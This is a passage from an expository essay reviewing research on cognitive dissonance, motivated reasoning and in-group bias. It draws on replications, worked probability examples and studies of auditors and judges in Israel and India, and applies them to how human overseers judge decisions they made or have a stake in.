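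The replication team answered the earlier commentaries in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They found nine earlier studies whose "unfree" participants had felt even freer than theirs, and whose researchers had all interpreted the results as support for the theory. They also warned against treating the reanalysis as evidence of cause and effect, since a student with strong views on fees might both feel less free while writing and be harder to persuade. Other critics had suggested that a short unrelated task before the essay might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that people are almost always doing something beforehand, so an effect that fragile would hardly ever occur in ordinary life.

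The team has the stronger argument on the central point. The experimenters raised students' sense of freedom by two points on a nine-point scale, and attitudes barely changed. If more freedom steadily produces more attitude change, an increase that large should have produced some. The critics can reply that freedom matters only below some threshold, and that few of these students fell below it, but then the steady relationship in the reanalysis is no longer good evidence for their view.

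The older evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 earlier experiments of this kind, with an average of about 17 people per condition. An experiment needs about 86 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the usual size in social psychology. The largest of the 104 had 70. None had a plan registered in advance. Experiments this small are unlikely to succeed so often, which suggests that researchers left many failures unpublished.

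### Choosing between a toaster and a lamp

Some research on dissonance uses choices rather than essays. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women students to rate eight household products, let each choose between two of them as a gift, and then asked for new ratings. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one, most clearly when the choice had been close. Brehm attributed this to dissonance created by the good points of the rejected product and the bad points of the chosen one.

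More than fifty years later, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the ratings would drift apart even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are noisy and a choice gives extra information about what a person liked all along. Suppose a woman's true liking for a product is either 4 or 6, and each rating she gives is randomly one point too high or too low. She rates a toaster and a lamp 5 each. Her true liking for each could be 4 or 6, so there are four equally likely cases. She takes whichever she truly prefers.

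| True liking: toaster | True liking: lamp | Product she takes | Product she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average: 5** | **5** | **5.5** | **4.5** |

When she rates the products again, the new errors cancel out on average, so the product she took gets 5.5 and the one she left gets 4.5. Her ratings have moved a point apart since the first time, although she likes each product as much as before. Brehm also studied women who received a product without choosing it, but that comparison doesn't remove the artefact, because being given a product reveals nothing about which one a woman prefers.

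Researchers can solve this by having a second group rate everything twice before choosing. In the example, this group's ratings also drift a point apart, and the choice can't be the cause because it comes later. Researchers can then subtract this drift from the drift among people who choose after the first rating and before the second. If those people's ratings drift 1.3 points apart, the choice itself accounts for 0.3 points.

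Chen and Risen found the drift in their own control group, so the older results had at least exaggerated the effect. But when Enisman and colleagues pooled about forty studies with this kind of control in 2021, covering some 2,200 people, they found that choosing still changed preferences by about 0.4 standard deviations. Most of these studies were also small, so the true figure may be lower. The Swedish researchers who swapped photographs also found that people came to prefer faces they had rejected but believed they had chosen, even though Chen and Risen's artefact would have pushed the ratings the other way.

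There is therefore better evidence that choosing freely between options changes people's attitudes than that being free to refuse to write an essay does. It is still unclear whether discomfort causes the change, because choosing something may simply draw attention to its good points.

### The flying saucers that did not come

The most famous evidence for dissonance outside the laboratory comes from a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife. She expected a great flood on 21 December 1954, and believed that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences, along with paid observers. In their 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, they reported that when neither flood nor saucers came, committed members kept their faith and started seeking the publicity and converts they had avoided before.

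Kelly (2025) disputes this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, drawing on Festinger's newly unsealed papers. The group had recruited eagerly before the predicted date. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had announced the prophecy in a magazine that September, and the researchers' own notes describe members pressing five teenage boys to accept that they were among the elect. On Christmas Day, after the prophecy failed, a paid observer saw no recruiting. The group soon broke up, and none of the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings defends the prophecy.

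The researchers had also interfered at the decisive moment. The group revered Riecken, one of the book's authors, as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out, then returned and said his doubts were gone. This cheered Martin and prompted her to write a new message, which said the group's light had persuaded God to call off the flood. The book used this as its central example of believers explaining away a failure.

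Kelly is less convincing on whether Martin recanted. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. These remarks abandon the original prediction, but they also revise what it had meant, which is the kind of adjustment dissonance theory predicts. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief (*Alarm Bells Went Off*) that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief in general after the prophecy failed.

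The Harmon-Joneses point out in a column on QOSHE that Festinger never predicted that beliefs would always grow stronger, or stay that way. This defends the theory, but the case can no longer support the claim that a failed prophecy leads believers to seek converts. According to Kelly, researchers who studied other groups after failed prophecies generally did not find a rise in recruitment either.

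*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, reports that being conscripted did not lead people to justify their military service, and that harsher initiations did not make college fraternities more united. Defenders of the traditional theory can dismiss the first finding because conscripts had no choice, but the second is harder to dismiss because the students volunteered to join.

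### Putting more money into a failing choice

Overseers face a harder version of the problem when a decision they made begins to go wrong. People sometimes put more resources into a failing course of action because they already backed it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Barry Staw tested this in 1976 with 240 business students, who played an executive dividing a company's research money. Half chose which of two divisions should get the first $10 million, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and gave them another $20 million to divide.

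After bad results, students who had made the first choice themselves gave the division about $13 million on average, compared with about $9.4 million from students who had inherited the choice. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, since more money might still prove the first decision right. In a 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 samples, Sleesman and colleagues found that people tend to persist more when they were responsible for the original decision.

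But Chen and Risen's point about choices applies here too. Students who pick a division probably saw more promise in it to begin with, while those who inherit one may have preferred the other. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who inherited a decision they agreed with persisted about as much as those who had made it themselves. Part of what looks like self-justification may therefore be people sticking to an opinion they already held.

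Staw's experiment also has no right answer, because giving a struggling division more money can be sensible. Suppose a hospital has spent $8 million on a system, needs $2 million more to finish it, and expects $5 million of benefit from the finished system. It should finish, even though the project as a whole will lose money. If the expected benefit falls to $1 million, it should stop. The $8 million is irrelevant in both cases. Escalation is an error only when past spending, or the wish to have been right, changes the decision.

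### The overseer who signed

Suppose now that the radiologist approved a diagnostic tool last year and has just received a report of a serious error. She is reluctant to withdraw it. A newly arrived colleague thinks it should go. This disagreement doesn't show that she is biased, because she may have better evidence. If careful trials had left her 95% sure that the tool was safe, and such a report is three times as likely from an unsafe tool as from a safe one, she should still be about 86% sure:

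0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.86

A colleague who started at 50% should now be at 25%. The hospital can give him the trial results to test whether the gap comes from evidence. If he reads them and still disagrees, evidence alone is less likely to explain her confidence.

The experiments suggest that if she picked the tool over a rival product, the choice itself may have raised her opinion of it a little. If she had to write the case for approval, the writing may have done the same, and the replication gives no reason to think that acting on her manager's orders would have protected her. These effects are small, so they should matter mainly when the decision to withdraw the tool is close. The replication measured attitudes minutes after the essay, so it can't show whether such a shift would last a year.

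She might also privately doubt the tool but defend it out of self-interest rather than dissonance, because withdrawing it would reveal her mistake. Protecting her from punishment for admitting her doubts might then help more than asking her to think harder, which would do nothing because she already knows the tool may be unsafe.

Some of the best evidence from real institutions concerns bad loans, which a bank manager can either write off or keep on the books in the hope that they will be repaid. Staw and two colleagues followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and reported in 1997 that banks wrote off more bad loans after a change of senior managers, as one would expect if the people who approved the loans were slow to give up on them. But a new manager can blame the losses on a predecessor and benefits from taking them early, so the faster write-offs alone don't show which manager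 judged the loans more accurately.

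## Do people reason towards the conclusions they want?

A bank manager who keeps a bad loan on the books may know that the borrower won't repay it. Or he may have come to believe that the borrower will recover, because he readily accepted every hopeful sign and doubted every bad one. The second case is motivated reasoning, and it is harder for a bank to deal with than a lie because the manager is reporting what he sincerely thinks.

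### Wanting the right answer and wanting a particular one

Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. A radiologist deciding whether a shadow is a tumour normally has an accuracy goal. She may also have a directional goal when she judges whether software she championed should have caught the tumour.

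Wanting to be accurate generally makes people think harder. In one experiment Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their impressions of someone's personality considered more alternatives, predicted that person's other answers better and were less overconfident. But trying harder helps only if people know a better method. In another experiment, people who expected to have to justify their predictions let irrelevant details weaken those predictions more than other participants did.

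Kunda thought that wanting a particular conclusion affects reasoning mainly by changing what people look for. A student who wants to believe she will do well may recall more of her successes than her failures, then construct a theory about why her personality suits academic work. Someone who checked her reasons one at a time might find nothing false, because her mistake is not noticing that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

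Wanting a particular conclusion can even improve someone's reasoning. In one puzzle, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run was green, but only 15% of the city's cabs are green. The chance that the cab was green is about 41%, but most people ignore the 15% and answer close to 80%. In an experiment Kunda describes, people who played the green cab company's lawyer did use the share of green cabs, and when it was low they gave much lower estimates of the chance that the cab was green. Perhaps they searched until they found a rule that helped their client, although they may just have thought harder.

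People also apply harsher tests to unwelcome evidence. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Each group was more critical of the methods in the study it disagreed with. Participants complained of small samples and missing controls, which are good reasons to doubt a study, but whether they raised these objections depended on the study's conclusion.

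People can bias a decision by rechecking only the results they dislike, even when each test is fair. Suppose a hospital checks 100 safe tools and 100 unsafe ones, using a test that gives the wrong result 10% of the time. A reviewer who accepts every first result will pass 10 unsafe tools. Another reviewer wants the tools to pass, so she repeats the test when a tool fails, but never when it passes, and accepts the second result. She passes the same 10 unsafe tools, plus 9 of the 90 that failed the first time, for a total of 19 (assuming the two tests' errors are independent). She could defend every repeat as caution, and point out that the repeats correctly passed nine safe tools that had failed at first.

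### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues (2013) reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that motivated reasoning was stronger among people who were better with numbers. Hospitals and regulators therefore may not be able to prevent it by hiring overseers who are good with evidence. The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then asked them to interpret a small table of results from an invented experiment.

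Some participants read about a new cream for skin rashes, and others read about cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The numbers in the table were the same each time, but the researchers swapped the column headings, so that the right answer was sometimes that the cream or ban worked and sometimes that it made things worse. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, a later study, illustrates the problem with these figures:

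| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The table supports the conclusion that gun control reduced crime, because crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control than of the cities without it. Gun control looks harmful at a glance because crime rose in far more of the gun-control cities than it fell in, and because it rose in 223 cities with gun control compared with 107 without.

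Most of Kahan and colleagues' participants (59%) got the answer wrong. When the data were about the skin cream, numeracy helped and politics made no meaningful difference. About 75% of people in the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly, compared with 48% of the top half as a whole. When the data were about the gun ban, people did better if the right answer suited their politics. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that this advantage was 25 percentage points for people who got three of the nine numeracy questions right and 45 points for people who got seven right.

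Kahan and colleagues attribute the difference to when people work through the numbers. Numerate and less numerate people alike accept a quick reading that suits them, and get the answer wrong. When the quick reading is unwelcome, numerate people check it and find the mistake, while less numerate people often can't. This would make expertise both useful and risky in an overseer, because an expert would be better at finding faults in evidence she disliked but no better at finding them in evidence she liked.

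These estimates are uncertain. The 20-point difference between the two advantages has a margin of error of 16 points. When the right answer was unwelcome, numerate Democrats were still 11 points ahead of less numerate ones in the model, plus or minus 20 points, so numeracy might have helped them quite a lot.

Kahan and colleagues also argue that such reasoning can serve a person's interests. An ordinary citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but an opinion his group rejects can lose him friends, so he has more reason to agree with the group than to be accurate. An overseer's opinion, however, can decide whether a dangerous product stays in use.

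### Trying to repeat the result

Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the study after publishing their plan. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), some of whom worked on that replication, write in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* that it found no evidence that numerate people were more biased. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, class its findings as mixed. By their count, six independent teams had failed to reproduce the numeracy effect, three had found mixed results, and one had reproduced it, in Australia.

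The original researchers replied that many of these attempts used small samples of people who were easy to recruit. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore surveyed 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the American population. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. The survey kept the original numbers but used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

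People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But this advantage was practically the same at every level of numeracy, and more numerate people did better whether or not the answer was welcome. On gun control, a welcome answer improved performance by 19 points among people in the lower half for numeracy and by only 2 points among those in the upper half. The original study found the reverse pattern, though the difference between the halves here was not statistically significant. The gun-control result also comes from about 470 people, fewer than the roughly 550 who saw the gun-ban problem in the original study. The pooled result across all five topics is much better evidence.

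Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general but no added effect of numeracy. Maguire and colleagues asked about 1,500 Americans to interpret numbers about COVID-19 and found no politically motivated reasoning. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, numerate people were better at telling two invented studies apart, but the data were inconclusive about whether they leaned less towards the side they favoured.

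So there is little reason to prefer overseers who are bad at arithmetic. The evidence also doesn't suggest that hiring numerate overseers would remove the bias. In the largest of these studies, more numerate people were more accurate, but the gap in their accuracy between problems with welcome and unwelcome answers was no smaller.

### Are both sides equally biased?

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu, Clark and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In each experiment, liberals and conservatives evaluated information that was identical except for whether it supported their political side. The average effect was a correlation of 0.245, or a gap of about half a standard deviation between ratings of welcome and unwelcome information. The correlation was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

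In their critique *False Equivalence*, Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that earlier researchers had chosen topics and materials for other purposes, and in ways that tended to hide differences between left and right. They also denied that the experiments measured bias, because someone who rates a study higher for fitting what she already knows may not violate any standard of accuracy or consistency.

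Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that the experiments covered many of the main issues in American politics and gave both sides similar opportunities to show bias. They had also tried to choose studies whose results prior beliefs could not easily explain. But they urged researchers to stop making broad claims about liberals and conservatives that ignore time and context. Differences between left and right may depend on the kind of claim. Linköping University (2025) reports that a doctoral thesis by Julia Aspernäs found right-leaning people more likely to accept conspiracy theories, but not other kinds of misinformation, while people of every ideology tended to accept political claims that fitted their beliefs.

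For oversight, whether Baron and Jost are right about what the experiments measure matters more than which party is more biased. If they are right, people with no preference for either conclusion could produce half a standard deviation of "partisan bias".

### The same pattern without a motive

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand develop this objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. Experimenters can randomly assign the evidence people read, but not their political party. Democrats and Republicans may want different things to be true about guns, but they also start with different beliefs because they have read different newspapers and trusted different people. Comparing the two groups therefore can't separate the effects of their wishes and their beliefs.

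A small calculation shows how much prior beliefs can affect people's judgment of evidence. Two people read a study that supports a claim. Before reading it, one thinks the claim is 90% likely to be true and the other thinks it is 10% likely, but both think the study is equally likely to be sound or unsound. They also agree that a sound study reports the truth 90% of the time and an unsound one 50% of the time.

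The believer expects a sound study to support the claim in two ways: the claim is true and the study is right, or the claim is false and the study is wrong. The chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An unsound study would support it half the time. After seeing support, she should therefore put the chance that the study is sound at

0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.50) ≈ 62%

The doubter expects a sound study to support the claim only 18% of the time, so the same calculation gives 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.50), or about 26%.

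| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true, before reading | 90% | 10% |
| Study is sound, before reading | 50% | 50% |
| Study is sound, after reading | 62% | 26% |
| Claim is true, after reading | 95% | 21% |

If an experimenter asked these two readers to rate the study, their ratings would look like motivated reasoning, even though neither reader cares whether the claim is true. It is often sensible to doubt a surprising result, such as a bathroom scale reading twenty kilos lower than it did the night before.

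But both readers also became more confident in the claim. Thinking that a study is probably bad shouldn't make an impartial reader less sure of the claim it supports. In the capital punishment experiment, people who had read only one study, and no criticisms of it, moved towards its conclusion whatever they had thought before, as the calculation predicts. After they had read both studies and the criticisms, their attitudes became more extreme. The calculation doesn't predict this, because in its simple model one study for and one against would cancel out and leave both readers where they started. More complicated models can produce some polarisation even when nobody is motivated to reach a particular conclusion, so this result isn't conclusive either.

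Prior beliefs can also cause real errors. The doubter has already used her low opinion of the claim to mark the study down to 26%. If she then treats that 26% as an independent assessment when deciding how far to change her view of the claim, she counts the same doubt twice and ends at about 15% rather than 21%. An overseer might make this mistake innocently by writing "weak study" in a file and, a week later, reading the note as a separate reason to ignore the result.

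Expectations may also have affected answers in Kahan and colleagues' study. People of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the gun ban had increased crime. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggested that many people on both sides expected a ban not to work. If so, this expectation affected answers about as much as politics affected the answers of less numerate people.

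Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate motive from prior belief by asking people what they already believed about the policy's effects. Controlling for these beliefs reduced the political advantage only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Separately, a correct answer that fitted people's prior beliefs added about 6 points. The political advantage that remained is some evidence for a motive, but survey answers measure belief imperfectly, so the control can remove only the part of a belief that the survey captured.

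Kunda recognised in 1990 that apparent motivated reasoning might instead reflect prior beliefs, and some of her own work tried to separate the two. She gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the danger was described as serious. Men showed no such difference, although men who consumed a lot of caffeine presumably had much the same beliefs about it as women who did. Wanting the article to be false explains this pattern better than prior belief does. Still, the women had chosen their own habits, so those who consumed a lot of caffeine might have differed from the others in ways nobody measured.

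### Giving people a side at random

The best way to answer the objection is to assign the motive at random. If a coin toss decides which conclusion will benefit each person, the two groups should start with the same beliefs on average, so any later difference between them must come from the side they were given.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments of this kind. Pairs of participants read testimony from a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they bargained over a settlement for real money. Delay cost them both money, and if they failed to agree, the amount a judge had already awarded set the payment. Before bargaining, each participant privately guessed the judge's award and earned a bonus if the guess was close.

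The experimenters told some pairs which side they were on before they read the testimony and told others only afterwards. Among pairs who knew their sides first, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their sides after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and only 6% failed to settle. Everyone had the same information and the same reason to want a good deal by the time they bargained, but only the pairs who knew their sides first had wanted a particular outcome while they were reading.

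This fits Kunda's account of selective search. A person who knows she represents the motorcyclist notices the driver's speed and remembers it. If she learns her side an hour later, she can't go back and notice different things. Babcock and Loewenstein also conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of the information. The bias cost people money in lost bonuses and failed settlements, so they were probably not just posturing. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports another bargaining experiment, in which the more biased the two sides were about what was fair, the longer their costly strikes lasted.

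Babcock and Loewenstein describe a study that found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The two sides often argue about what comparable districts pay, and the unions picked comparison districts with higher salaries than the boards did. The negotiators were not randomly assigned to their sides, so the study is weaker evidence of cause, but they were experienced and the stakes were real.

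### Auditors and their clients

Auditors are a closer model for overseers than bargainers, who are supposed to take a side. An auditor is supposed to be impartial, since her job is to check a company's accounts on behalf of people who can't check them themselves. Yet the company usually pays the auditor and can replace her.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether affiliation with a party that has a stake in the result affects what people believe or only what they are willing to say in public. Participants with such an affiliation first judged evidence publicly, then gave private judgements with clear incentives to be objective. If they had only been pleasing their clients, their private judgements should have returned to neutral. Instead, the private judgements stayed close to the public ones, and Moore and colleagues infer that people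 believed their own biased assessments.

In an earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) applied the idea to the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s. They call the process moral seduction, because they think professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. Unlike an auditor who knowingly signs false accounts, one who has gradually come to see a client's aggressive accounting as reasonable doesn't fear exposure, because they don't think they have done anything wrong.

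These experiments are more relevant to oversight than those on partisans, because overseers often acquire a stake with the job. A company's safety tester may hold shares in it, or a hospital may ask the radiologist who chose a diagnostic tool to review its errors. The randomised experiments show that a stake can shift people's private judgement even when they start with no more reason than the other side to believe the conclusion that suits them.

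The bargaining results also bear on the suggestion, discussed by Hutmacher and colleagues, that wishes bias reasoning only when they touch on a person's identity. A coffee drinker, for example, might resist bad news about coffee because being a coffee drinker is part of who she is. The bargainers had held their roles as motorcyclist or driver for less than an afternoon, which seems too short a time for a role to become an identity. An overseer's stake in a product may therefore bias her reasoning even without years of loyalty to it.

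It's harder to say how large the effect would be in real oversight. The legal case and the valuations had no obvious right answer, and Kunda's account implies less bias where the facts make the preferred conclusion hard to justify. A test that a device plainly fails is harder to explain away than an ambiguous report about one patient. Real auditors also have professional standards to follow and can be sued for getting it wrong. On the other hand, they may spend years with a client whose fees pay their salaries, whereas participants in an experiment spend an hour with theirs.

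## How strongly do people favour their own group, and does it reach official decisions?

An auditor who spends years with one client may start to feel that she belongs to the company. Psychologists have found that people can favour their own group after only a few minutes in it, even when the group is arbitrary. It is less clear whether officials do the same when they must follow rules and could lose their jobs.

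### Dots, painters and pennies

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, wanted to start with groups so trivial that nobody would favour their own, then add features one at a time until favouritism appeared, but it appeared before they had added any. Schoolboys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen, or said which of two abstract painters they preferred, Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters told each boy privately which group his answers had put him in, but had in fact assigned the groups at random. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each then divided real money between two other boys, knowing only which group each recipient belonged to.

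The boys couldn't divide the money freely. They had to pick one column from a matrix of paired payments. One matrix had 13 columns, of which these are the first, the middle and the last:

| | First column | Middle column | Last column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy in own group gets | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Boy in other group gets | 1 | 13 | 25 |
| Total | 8 | 26 | 44 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 0 | −6 |

A boy who wants the most money for his own group, or the most from the experimenters overall, should choose the last column. Only a boy who wants his group to get more than the other has a reason to choose the first. Tajfel and colleagues found that the wish to maximise the difference between the groups had the clearest effect on choices, while the total paid out had no significant effect. Few boys pursued that difference ruthlessly, and many choices were compromises between favouring their own group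 and being fair.

A single choice can be ambiguous, so researchers compare a discriminatory strategy with a more generous one using what Ramsey, in *Group bias and discrimination*, calls "pull" scores. They can calculate a score by showing the same matrix again with the two rows swapped. The last column now gives the boy's own group 25 and the other group 19, so it offers both the largest lead and the largest total. A boy who cares only about the total picks the last column both times and scores 0, while one who cares only about the lead moves from the first column to the last and scores 12.

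The result has held up better than many from that period of psychology. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Spuntrup, 2025) used webcams to track people's eyes while they made such choices. The study found favouritism in every country, though its strength varied, according to the textbook chapter *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas). The chapter adds that people favour their group more when they think they chose it, and less when experimenters first remind them of egalitarian values.

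Nobody yet knows whether people who favour a meaningless group are also the ones who favour their relatives or compatriots. *PSA008*, a Psychological Science Accelerator project across many countries, is designed to test this by comparing the three kinds of favouritism.

### Pride or expected favours?

Tajfel later explained the boys' choices using social identity theory, which he developed with John Turner. The theory holds that people get part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they want their group to come out ahead, even if that costs the group money.

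The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues offered another explanation, that people expect members of a group to favour one another. Each boy in Bristol would also be paid according to other boys' choices. A boy who expected his own group to favour him might have thought it right, or prudent, to favour them in return.

The theories make different predictions when group membership is secret. Suppose Anna knows that Ben is in her group, but Ben doesn't know that she is in his. She can't expect him to treat her as a fellow member, so on Yamagishi's theory she has little reason to favour him, but on Tajfel's theory she should favour him anyway.

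*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled the research on people who could give something up to benefit somebody else. People cooperated more with their own group by 0.32 standard deviations. This means that a random person dealing with her own group would be more cooperative than a random person dealing with another group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The effect was 0.42 standard deviations when each person's earnings depended on what the other did, but only 0.19 when one person divided money and the other had to accept it. It was also stronger when both people knew they shared a group than when only one did.

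Expected favours therefore seem to account for much of the bias, but the 0.19 is hard to explain that way. Some of it may come from uncertainty rather than loyalty. Chakraborty and Henkel (2025), in *The Role of Interpersonal Uncertainty in Prosocial Behavior*, point out that people who give money away don't know how much good it will do the recipient, and may be less sure about strangers who are unlike them. They found similar patterns when they removed the social consequences of the choices, which suggests that caution in the face of this uncertainty produces part of what looks like favouritism.

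### Compatriots and foreigners

National groups are closer to the ones that matter in disputes over weapons or dangerous technology. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. People cooperated more with compatriots than with foreigners, to a similar degree in all the nations studied. They favoured compatriots just as much when their decisions were private as when they were public. This counts against any version of Yamagishi's theory in which people favour their group to protect their reputations, because a private decision can't damage a reputation.

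*Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism* (2024) describes a trust experiment with 3,236 people in 17 societies. Participants who identified more strongly with their nation trusted compatriots more. Psychologists at the University of Cologne reported in November 2025 that people in 25 countries were more generous towards foreigners whose nations they saw as similar to their own.

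People who treat compatriots better than foreigners aren't necessarily hostile to foreigners, because they may just be especially kind to compatriots. Romano and colleagues therefore included partners whose nationality was not given. If people treat compatriots better than these unidentified partners, but treat foreigners the same as them, the gap comes from favouritism. It comes at least partly from hostility if they treat foreigners worse than unidentified partners. Balliet and colleagues concluded from studies with such comparisons that the gap came from favouring one's own group rather than from hostility to others.

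The boys' matrices suggest something nastier, since moving from the last column to the first leaves the other group's boy 24 worse off and nobody better off. But this may reflect the design of the matrices, in which a lead over the other group was the only thing a loyal boy could get by giving up money. Some studies also find that people discriminate less when handing out fines or other penalties than when handing out rewards, though Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues call the evidence inconsistent.

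### Judges in Israel

Judges are a good test of whether in-group bias persists in official decisions. They have training, a duty to be impartial and a written record of their decisions. Courts also often assign cases in a way that no party controls, which makes it less likely that outcomes differ only because judges from different groups hear different kinds of cases.

*Judicial ingroup bias in the shadow of terrorism* (Shayo and Zussman, 2011) examines disputes between Jews and Arabs in Israeli small claims courts from 2000 to 2004, during the second Palestinian uprising. The cases went to Jewish or Arab judges effectively at random. A claim was about 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to succeed when the judge came from the claimant's group. The bias was greater where there had been more terrorism near the court in the previous year.

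In *Conflict and the persistence of ethnic bias* (Shayo and Zussman, 2017), the same researchers found that the bias had not generally weakened in 2007–2010, after the violence subsided. Bias remained higher in places that had seen more violence, apparently for reasons other than the judges' own exposure to it.

### Judges in India

*In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) covers over five million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018, a sample orders of magnitude larger than the Israeli one. In Indian trial courts, the police station and the charge determine which courtroom hears a case, and judges rotate between courtrooms every few months. The researchers used software to infer religion and gender from names, then compared defendants facing similar charges in the same court and month.

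To test for bias, researchers compared how often Muslim and non-Muslim judges acquitted defendants of each group. Non-Muslim judges acquitted Muslim defendants 0.8 percentage points more often than Muslim judges did, and non-Muslim defendants 0.7 points more often. If judges favoured their own religion, the second gap would be clearly larger than the first, but it was 0.1 points smaller. For both religion and gender, the data rule out a bias of more than 0.6 points, in courts that acquit about 18% of defendants.

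The study could have missed a real bias because in about half of the cases the judge who decided was not the one originally assigned, and because most of the records don't say clearly whether the defendant won or lost. But the results were much the same in cases decided by the original judge, and in cases with a clear outcome. More seriously, the method can't detect a prejudice that all judges share. If Muslim and Hindu judges were equally harsh on Muslims, the estimated bias would still be zero.

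Ash and colleagues did find bias when the judge and the defendant shared a rare surname, which often indicates the same caste. This raised the chance of acquittal by about 3 percentage points, although some of these pairs may have been relatives. They also estimated that judges favoured defendants of their own religion by an extra 2 percentage points during Ramadan. That result is weak, because it came from one of four tests of situations that might make identity more noticeable, and its p-value was 0.09. If there were no bias in any of the four, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about a third. The abstract of the version published in 2025 doesn't mention the Ramadan result.

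### An average of zero

A zero average doesn't show that every judge is impartial, because some could favour their own religion while others lean the opposite way. Yoresh and Zou (2026) argue that this is the case in *The Lifecycle of Judicial Bias*, which uses the same Indian records to estimate the bias of individual judges. When they rank judges by how much they favour defendants of their own religion, a same-religion defendant's relative chance of acquittal is 7.5 percentage points higher with a judge three quarters of the way up the ranking than with one a quarter of the way up.

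The true spread could be a good deal smaller than 7.5 points. The 12,784 judges decided a little over 310 cases each on average, and about 60 of those had a defendant of another religion. With so few cases, luck alone would put something like 6 or 7 points between the same two judges even if both were perfectly fair. Yoresh and Zou corrected for this kind of noise, but they report that the correction barely changed the distribution, which is surprising.

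In Uttar Pradesh, judges exposed to Hindu-Muslim riots during their first five years of service later acquitted defendants of their own religion 17.5% more often. Riots later in a judge's career had no significant effect. Early riots also didn't have this effect on judges who had been working alongside colleagues of the other religion, especially colleagues of the same sex or a similar age. These findings don't depend on scoring individual judges.

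### Why the courts differ

Two further studies found opposite biases among judges. *Ethnic Bias in Judicial Decision Making* reports that Kenyan judges were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to grant appeals from their own ethnic group. In *Judges, Juveniles, and Ingroup Bias*, Depew, Eren and Mocan found that black and white judges in an American state were each more likely to lock up juveniles of their own race.

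| Courts | How cases reached judges | Cases | Effect of sharing the judge's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, small claims | Effectively at random | Jewish-Arab disputes, 2000–2004 | 17 to 20 points better |
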